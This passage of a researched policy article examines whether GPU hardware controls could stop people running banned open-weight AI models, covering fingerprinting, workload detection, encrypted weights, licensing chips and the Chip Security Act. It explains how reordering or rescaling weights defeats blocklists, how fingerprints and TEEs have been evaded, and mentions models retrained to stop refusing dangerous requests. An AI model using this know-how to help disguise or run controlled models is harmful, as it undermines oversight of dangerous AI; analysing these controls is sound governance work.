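| 1 | 1 × 3 = 3, then 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 6 = 6, then 6 × 2 = 12 |
| −2 | −6 becomes 0, then 0 × 4 = 0 | −12 becomes 0, then 0 × 2 = 0 |

The results match for every input, although the file now contains different numbers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that the results stay the same when you multiply the unit's incoming weights, and any constant it adds to its input, by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Computers store numbers in binary, so doubling and halving normally don't introduce a rounding error.

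*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that the rule fails for units that bend their input along a smooth curve. But many language models use gated units, which multiply two numbers, only one of which passes through a curve. Doubling the weights that produce the other number and halving the outgoing weights leaves the result unchanged.

Reordering works with any type of unit because the network adds up the units' contributions, so their order within a layer doesn't matter as long as each unit keeps its own weights. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and layers in real models have thousands of units, so no blocklist could contain every version. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists similar changes for other common parts of a network.

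Many people also change model files without trying to evade anything. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for most home graphics cards, but only 7 gigabytes at 4 bits. People therefore share versions with rounded weights, which give slightly different answers. Others train a model further, for example on legal documents or in a new language, which changes its weights and behaviour. A popular model soon exists as many different files.

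### Fingerprints that survive changes

Companies that suspect a competitor of copying their model have the same problem, and researchers have been developing fingerprints for them that don't rely solely on matching the exact file. In the example above, the product of the two weights stays 12 after the change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) extends this idea to tables of weights, building a fingerprint from products that stay the same when the weights are scaled or reordered. *FNF* (2026) instead compares how groups of units respond to the same inputs, and it still recognised related models after scaling and reordering.

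Further training doesn't easily erase a model's origin either. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models in pairs and correctly identified all 69 pairs that shared an origin. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the number originally used to train its parent. Reordering a model's units defeated their first tests, so they developed another that matches up the two models' units before comparing them. The new test also worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch.

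False alarms are a harder problem for some methods. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on models from seven families and counted a similarity score of at least 0.5 as a match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 100% |
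| REEF | Internal responses | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Internal responses | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP, their own method | How responses change from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF reported every pair of unrelated models as related. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to a statistical error that makes even random numbers look similar, and partly to training, since models trained on similar text for similar tasks represent that text in similar ways. TrFP avoids the problem by measuring how strongly each layer changes the model's internal numbers as it processes 200 test inputs. It still worked after rounding, further training, merging with other models, and deliberate attempts to remove the fingerprint through training.

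These are good results for a court case, where an expert has both models and can run them. A check on a graphics card would be much harder. The card receives unlabelled blocks of numbers, along with instructions, from software that the owner controls. That software could present a harmless model for checking and then load another. TrFP also relies on keeping its test inputs secret, but a card that performed the check offline would have to contain them. Someone who extracted them from one card could use them to disguise a model for everyone.

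A match shows that two models have a common origin, but it is little evidence that either is dangerous. A harmless medical assistant built from a banned model would still match it. Zhu and colleagues count a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as independent, so such a model could inherit dangerous abilities without matching. Training one would take far more resources than reordering a file, though.

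An investigator can check some fingerprints without access to the weights, by asking the model certain questions and looking for answers that identify it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could evade ten such schemes, most of them completely, while still giving users good answers.

### Recognising inference

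A graphics card could check for signs of inference, the running of a trained model, instead of examining the file. But most research on recognising AI work is meant to help inspectors find out whether a data centre is secretly training a large model.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings once a second that Nvidia cards already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of card, including three consumer models. It was less reliable on types of card missing from its training data, especially when applied across consumer and data-centre models, and it detected the best-disguised training only 43 per cent of the time. It also misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training. An inspector can follow up a false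 alarm by asking questions, but a card that blocked work automatically would stop a legitimate program.

The owner could falsify these readings unless the card protected them, so other researchers measure the card's power use from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre card. They recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work, and could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stands out mainly because it regularly pauses to update the weights, which briefly lowers power use.

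The classifier achieved this on models it had never encountered, because inference with one language model looks much like inference with another. This similarity helps an inspector searching for hidden training, but it makes it much harder to block one model while permitting the rest.

Power readings can reveal somewhat more than the type of work. *Energon* (2025) reports identifying a model's family from a card's power and heat more than 89 per cent of the time on average, along with details such as its number of layers. But an original model and a version trained to stop refusing dangerous requests can have exactly the same structure, so that they do the same multiplications in the same order with slightly different numbers.

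The same model file can serve lawful and unlawful purposes. One person may ask the model to find security flaws in their own website, and another may ask it to do the same to someone else's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists detecting malicious cyber activity from data about a computer's workload as an unsolved problem.

Power readings also don't show exactly how much work a card has done, because many low-energy operations can draw as much power as a few high-energy ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this could conceal on Nvidia A100 cards. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the work its operator had declared. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number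 format. A schedule designed to avoid detection hid at least 41 per cent. Tighter rules for the operator, including letting the inspector repeat the declared work, reduced the worst case to about 6 per cent.

It is easier to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector to recognise an H200 GPU that was idle or running inference with one small model. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods containing training, including training he had disguised, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

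When idle time was left out of the permitted examples, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the card was idle. A data centre that does only a few kinds of work can give an inspector a complete list of them, but the owner of a home computer would have to list every game, video editor and unfinished program they might ever run.

A card could instead slow anything that looks like inference, as one forum user claimed Nvidia's RTX 5090D does. This might work for a while, but it would also slow permitted chatbots, photo editors and the many games that use AI to sharpen their graphics.

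### Allowing only approved models

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post, proposes that graphics cards refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, much as websites obtain certificates to show that they encrypt their visitors' data. Such an allowlist does not need to recognise forbidden models, because the card refuses any file without a valid signature, and altering a signed file makes its signature invalid.

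The author admits that nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, and suggests certifying instead that a file is the developer's unaltered original. That would also block harmless modified versions made by researchers and hobbyists, so the author would apply the rule only to models powerful enough to be dangerous.

With that exception, the card would again have to recognise what it is running. An unsigned file doesn't show how dangerous it is, and the card can't easily tell whether a table of numbers belongs to a powerful language model, a weak one or a weather simulation. The file's size is a clue, but the owner can hide it by loading the file in pieces. They can also write a program that runs the model without identifying it to the card as a model.

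To close these gaps, the card would have to block every unsigned program, including games and scientific software. It would also have to limit approved programs that run other people's code, such as web browsers and programming tools. The attacks on the Xbox and the Switch 2 started in approved apps of this kind, Game Script and SmileBASIC.

Software developers would need a way to test their own work. Apple lets them sign apps for their own phones, but a similar rule for graphics cards would let an owner sign a program that runs the forbidden model. If the manufacturer had to review each program first, a student would have to wait for approval to run a first exercise in graphics programming. An allowlist can work, as it did for years on the Xbox One, but only if the card is restricted much like a console, running only programs approved by its manufacturer.

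A reader of the forum post suggested building the check into Nvidia's chips, as Apple does with the iPhone's signature check. The iPhone shows that such a check can be hard to break. But Apple's check covers programs, not the data they open, so an approved app can load a model that Apple has never seen.

### One break or many

Hardware controls have one advantage over DRM. A decrypted film plays almost anywhere, but if a graphics card blocks a model, each owner has to bypass the block on their own machine, even though the model is free to download. Biddle's argument that one skilled copier can supply everyone doesn't directly apply, because people can't copy an unlocked card the way they copy a file.

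The size of this advantage depends on what the card checks. If it uses a blocklist, one person can disguise the model and post the new file, which will run on everyone's cards until the manufacturer adds it to the list. The disguised file is almost as easy to share as a decrypted film. An allowlist prevents this because the disguised file, like the original, has no signature, so people would have to attack the cards themselves.

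Even then, the work may be slight, because someone can turn a flaw in a driver or in updatable firmware into a program for other owners to download, as NiceHash did with its full unlock of the mining limiter. The proposal in the forum post would put the certificate check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its cards, where a downloaded tool could remove it. A check inside the chip would be much stronger. If breaking it meant soldering, as on later versions of the Switch, many people would give up.

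People might not need to break the check, because another card may not have it. Miners who wanted to avoid Nvidia's limit could buy older Nvidia cards or AMD cards. The forum post acknowledges that people could run new models on groups of older cards, though less efficiently and at greater cost. A rule to prevent this would have to cover every major manufacturer, and even then the old cards would take years to wear out.

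A computer's main processor can run models too. *I Know What You Said* (2025), a study of eavesdropping on local language models, tested ten programs for running them, including the popular llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, and all ten worked on the main processor. This is usually much slower than using a graphics card, and the largest models need more memory than most PCs have, so it works better for small models than for the most capable ones. Extending the control to main processors would mean restricting the part of the computer that also runs its other software.

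One unlocked machine can also serve people who have no suitable hardware. Nasery and colleagues assume an opponent who has a model's weights and sells access to the model over the internet while hiding which model it is. Customers need only a browser, so someone who breaks the control on a few powerful servers, or buys servers that never had it, could make the model available to thousands of people.

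A server is still easier to stop than a file. Each additional user takes computing time that somebody has to pay for, whereas another copy of a film costs almost nothing. The operator probably has to collect payments and may keep records of what customers ask. Police can seize the machine, or at least try to have it blocked, as they do with pirate streaming services. A server in a country that permits the model would be much harder for them to reach, and someone planning a serious crime may prefer to run the model privately.

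### Models sold with encrypted weights

Some developers want customers to run a model on their own machines without being able to copy it. These developers are in much the same position as a film studio, because they still have a secret to protect.

In a design that Nvidia has published for businesses, the developer delivers the model encrypted. The developer releases the decryption key only after remote attestation verifies that the customer's machine has the approved hardware and software, untampered with. The model then runs inside a trusted execution environment. The customer can keep confidential documents on the premises, and the developer keeps control of the weights.

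Other companies are trying to standardise the process. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a format that travels with the model and sets the conditions for releasing its key. If the customer's serving program differs from the approved one, the check can fail and the key stays locked. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips.

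Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a computer run a model without ever decrypting it. But *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for models, cites a test in which a model with only about 100 million weights took several minutes for a single pass. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that trusted execution environments are currently the only practical protection. The model therefore has to exist in readable form somewhere inside the customer's machine, just as a film does when it plays.

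A phone's trusted environment can easily hold a film's decryption key, but a language model may take up several gigabytes. According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), these environments have too little memory and are too slow to run a whole model. Some designs therefore scramble the weights and do most of the computation outside the trusted environment. The study found that the usual scrambling methods can't fully hide the weights' structure, however designers combine them.

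*TZ-LLM* (2025) protects the weights with ARM's TrustZone, but assumes that nobody will physically attack the phone's memory, which TrustZone doesn't encrypt. This protects the weights reasonably well from malicious software but much less well from the phone's owner. Data-centre hardware has a similar gap. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access can still recover readable weights from a graphics card's memory, even when the card supports confidential computing, Nvidia's name for its trusted environment.

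AACS2 used almost the same arrangement for Ultra HD discs, and researchers defeated it with signing keys from an outdated processor. A developer that sells models to a few hundred businesses has some advantages over a disc company. It can require current hardware, sue a customer who breaks the contract, and refuse new keys to a suspicious machine. If the developer sold the same model to millions of home users, it would have to accept old machines and anonymous owners, as streaming services do.

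People can also leak a model without defeating any hardware protection. In 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu, an internal model that the French company Mistral had shared privately with early users. Zhu and colleagues later used its weights to confirm that it came from Meta's Llama 2. A developer can use this kind of evidence against a company that builds a product on a leaked model, but can't use it to retrieve the copies.

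Once a decrypted copy of the model leaks, cancelling keys no longer helps, because the copy runs without a key. The developer may not mind much if it is about to sell a better model, just as a game publisher can tolerate a crack after the first few months. A government trying to keep a dangerous ability from the public needs the encryption to hold for as long as the ability remains dangerous. If the encryption fails sooner, the government needs graphics cards that can detect the model and block it.

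## Proposed controls in AI chips, and what they could reach on personal computers

Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for parts of a chip that report on, verify or restrict how people use it. Some of the best-known proposals for AI chips would make a chip stop working unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Others would check that nobody has smuggled it into another country. These proposals don't try to recognise a forbidden model. Most of the proposals concern the expensive chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres, not the graphics card in a home PC.

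### Permission that runs out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. The regulator could stop renewing licences for chips obtained in breach of export rules. The chips would also support remote attestation, so that a developer could prove how much computation a training run had used without revealing its data.

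Tying the licence to current firmware would prevent owners from running a chip on old firmware with a known flaw, as PlayStation 3 owners could do with their consoles by declining Sony's updates. Under CNAS's plan, a chip would stop working until its owner installed the fix. The update requirement would not help if the flaw were in the boot ROM.

The American research organisation RAND proposed offline licensing, in which a signed licence lets a chip do a set amount of work without a constant internet connection. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, so engineers could add a limit to the existing counters. This would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

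A third design, flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), adds a second processor that monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure protects this guard processor. Engineers can harden one enclosure more easily than the whole surface of a chip, but an attacker then only has to defeat that enclosure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guard processor would slow the chip down.

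Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the opposite approach and spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its job.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
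3. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops again when none is left.

An old licence won't work because the random number is different each time, as it is with Apple's approvals for installing iOS. The chip stops by default because a regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded building. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

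An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each of the two glitches in the Bliss attack on the Xbox One worked about one time in 100. An attack that needed ten independent glitches with those odds would succeed about once in 100 billion billion attempts. But a single voltage drop can affect the whole chip, so the blocks might not fail independently. Petrie proposes making each block run its check at a random moment, to prevent one drop from disabling many blocks at once.

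The blocks contain only a public key, so opening one reveals nothing useful. Theft of the authority's private key is the greater danger, because the thief could use it to license every chip at once. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. The authority would also have to keep good backups, since losing all the keys would permanently disable the chips.

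### Why a meter would miss a home user

Licences and meters limit how much a chip computes, and training a large model takes vastly more computation than using one. As Ansari notes, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Running a typical language model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. For a model with 14 billion weights, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes:

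2 × 14 billion × 1,000 = 2.8 × 10¹³ operations

A home user would have to request about 360 billion such answers to reach the training threshold. A regulator could set the limit much lower, but a gaming card can do 2.8 × 10¹³ operations in a few seconds, so a limit low enough to block one long answer would also stop a game almost as soon as it started.

An authority could refuse to license a person's card at all. That would stop the model from running on the card, along with everything else the owner uses the card for.

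### Is the iPhone a good precedent?

CNAS argues that much of the necessary technology is already widely used. It points out that iPhones block unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks chips in its own data centres, and many online games use the TPM to fight cheating.

Each example has limits as a precedent. The newest iPhones have no public jailbreak tool, but researchers have broken into them. Google owns the chips it checks, so it has no reason to fool the checks. An anti-cheat check keeps a player out of a match but doesn't restrict what else the PC runs. The main difficulty, which CNAS acknowledges, is that companies don't usually design commercial versions of these features to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. CNAS recommends starting with firmware, then making chips that show evidence of tampering, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof.

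The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) calls the proposals conceptually very similar to DRM. He accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave has largely held up, but argues that anyone trying to defeat an export control will invest far more than a jailbreaker. A government can buy many chips to practise on, and may try to steal the source code or compromise the engineers who wrote it. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a tool of AI policy, has also urged restraint.

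Rohlf's test for a good design is whether an attacker must repeat the work for every chip. A design would fail if one software flaw affected all the chips, and would do much better if the attacker had to use custom equipment to extract a different key from each one. Similarly, Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious aim.

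The owner of a gaming PC has far less money to spend than a government, so a lock that a government could break might still stop most people at home. But hobbyists who break a chip often publish their method, which a government has no need to do.

### Cheap attacks on protected servers

Three attacks that academic researchers published in 2025 support Rohlf's doubts about existing hardware. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all defeat trusted execution environments in server processors from Intel, AMD or both. These environments encrypt the data they keep in memory. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, where they could observe or redirect the encrypted traffic. Because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, they got enough information to defeat the protection.

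The equipment for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 each. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the current type, DDR5. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. TEE.fail also used forged reports to undermine the confidential-computing feature on Nvidia's data-centre chips.

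Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for cloud services, whose customers can't open the servers, but it is a problem for a regulator when the chip's owner is the suspected attacker. All three attacks require opening the computer, which the owner of a home PC can do with a screwdriver.

The attacks might not work on the newer designs. Petrie's blocks have no secret key to extract, and flexHEG's enclosure is meant to keep probes away from the circuits. But neither design has had the years of hostile testing that exposed the flaws in Intel's and AMD's products.

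### What engineers can build now

Ansari's survey, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ones that are ready mostly monitor large facilities:

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it could find out about a home PC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Nothing, because no cloud company is involved |
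| Software that distinguishes training from other work | Deployable where the operator cooperates | Little without the owner's cooperation |
| Monitoring of a building's electricity use | Deployable for rough detection | Little, because one graphics card uses too little power to stand out |
| Identity checks on people who rent computing power | Near-term | Nothing, unless the owner also rents computing power |
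| Counters in the chip that enforce a limit | Needs research | How much the card has computed |

Ansari's ratings concern data centres, and the last column applies them to a home PC.

On-chip counters are the least developed of these mechanisms and the only ones that could limit a home PC directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. If work had begun when the survey came out, the counters would be widespread in data centres between late 2031 and 2034.

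He also argues that governments should not demand perfect locks. He thinks it would be enough for a treaty if tampering left evidence that inspectors could find, as in nuclear inspections. That is sensible for a few hundred large data centres, but no government could inspect the graphics card in every home.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to tell whether someone has illegally diverted an advanced AI chip to a country such as China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

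By 4 December 2026 the measure was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed the day before to attach it to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described this as the first time Scott had signalled support. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

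Two related measures would go into the same bill, one barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Act that the Michigan congressman offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to issue final rules. The department could accept several kinds of check, including periodic inspections, declarations by a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks over the internet.

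A location check of this kind relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through an optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives six milliseconds after the server sent the message, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The check depends on the signing key staying secret, because someone who extracted it could answer from an approved building while the chip worked elsewhere.

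In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects to the inspections in an earlier version of the bill. She argues that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Huizenga's text also uses the word "periodic", so the objection applies to it.

Huizenga's amendment is explicit about what the Act would not order the Commerce Department to do. The department would not have to require:

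- a kill switch, a block on use outside an approved area, or anything else that might hinder the chip's operation;
- physical changes to the hardware for location checks;
- any mechanism on exported products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use";
- any mechanism on chips inside the United States.

An American's gaming card is outside the Act for two of these reasons. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says that the draft bill excludes consumer hardware. The 2025 Senate text was less clear because it defined covered chips partly by their export classification. That definition might have included the fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, which exceeds the limit for exports to China.

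### Nvidia's position

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's chip-tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said that when he spoke privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

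Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but his account is plausible. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already work on the H100.

Nvidia may have worried more about its customers' reaction than about the engineering. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the company feared overseas buyers would stop trusting its chips if they suspected a backdoor. That suspicion would matter even if the location check were harmless, because a buyer in another country can't easily confirm that it is.

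By December, Nvidia was using location checks itself. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that American officials can audit them. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

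Nvidia can insist on Fleet Intelligence because neoclouds want to keep buying its chips. It has no such leverage over someone who has bought one graphics card from a shop. Nvidia also seems unlikely to block open-weight models voluntarily. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive's written testimony, called open models "important to America's freedom to innovate".

### Extending the controls to home PCs

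The CNAS report discusses consumer graphics cards only briefly. A footnote says manufacturers should ideally make these cards different enough from data-centre chips that the cards need no controls. The report adds that "some limited mechanisms" might be useful if the United States later restricted exports of the cards.

Petrie designed his off-switch for data-centre chips, which may run for weeks without a restart. Many people turn off their PC every night, which would reset each block's allowance to zero. The card would then need new licences every morning, and someone without an internet connection couldn't use it.

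The licensing system would also have to be much larger. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block each day, or two billion licences a day. At the same rate, 100 million home graphics cards would need 200 billion a day, or more than two million every second. A design with fewer blocks would need fewer licences, but an attacker would have fewer circuits to defeat.

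Manufacturers could put the blocks only in the circuits that speed up AI calculations. But some games use those circuits too, and a model could still run on the rest of the card, though more slowly.

### The machines people already own

Controls built into new chips would not affect computers already sold. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards for desktop PCs each year, and people keep them for years. The RTX 3060, the first card with Nvidia's mining limiter, went on sale in February 2021 and was still one of the most common cards in 2025 among players on Steam, the largest PC game store.

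A manufacturer could try to add a control to old cards through a driver or firmware update, but owners can keep the old driver, as some miners did. The manufacturer could force owners to update only if their cards already required a licence.

For new machines, the United States has more influence. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, design the main processors or graphics chips in nearly all PCs. But the Chinese company Moore Threads already sells gaming cards, though they are slower than the best American ones. Rohlf noted in 2024 that China planned to start 18 semiconductor projects that year. He warned that a control gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it. Ansari thinks the period in which a few countries dominate advanced chipmaking is already ending, and that it may not last much longer than the research his proposals need.

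### What one machine can run

Memory sets the first limit on what a home computer can run. At 4 bits per weight, a gigabyte holds about two billion weights.

| Machine | Memory | Most weights it could hold at 4 bits each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3060, original 2021 version | 12 GB | 24 billion |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | 32 GB | 64 billion |
| A high-end Mac or PC whose processors share one pool of memory | 128 GB | 256 billion |

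In practice the limits are lower, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is working on and for other programs. Machines with shared memory are usually slower than the best graphics cards, but many open models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which makes large models practical on these machines.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to ability, because newer small models often outperform older large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run open models about as capable as the best models of any kind from six to 12 months earlier. If that gap still held in December 2026, such a card could run models about as capable as the best from between December 2025 and June 2026. The real gap may be longer, because the estimate relied on benchmarks, and small models tend to do better on those than in everyday use. Even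 a two-year gap, though, would be much shorter than the five and a half to eight years that Ansari's figures imply for getting counters into most data-centre chips.

The largest open models are still too big for any machine in the table. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so people usually run models of that size on data-centre chips, their own or rented. Controls on those chips could affect who runs the most capable open models, at least until smaller ones catch up. The Chip Security Act would not do this, because a chip can pass a location check whatever model it is running.
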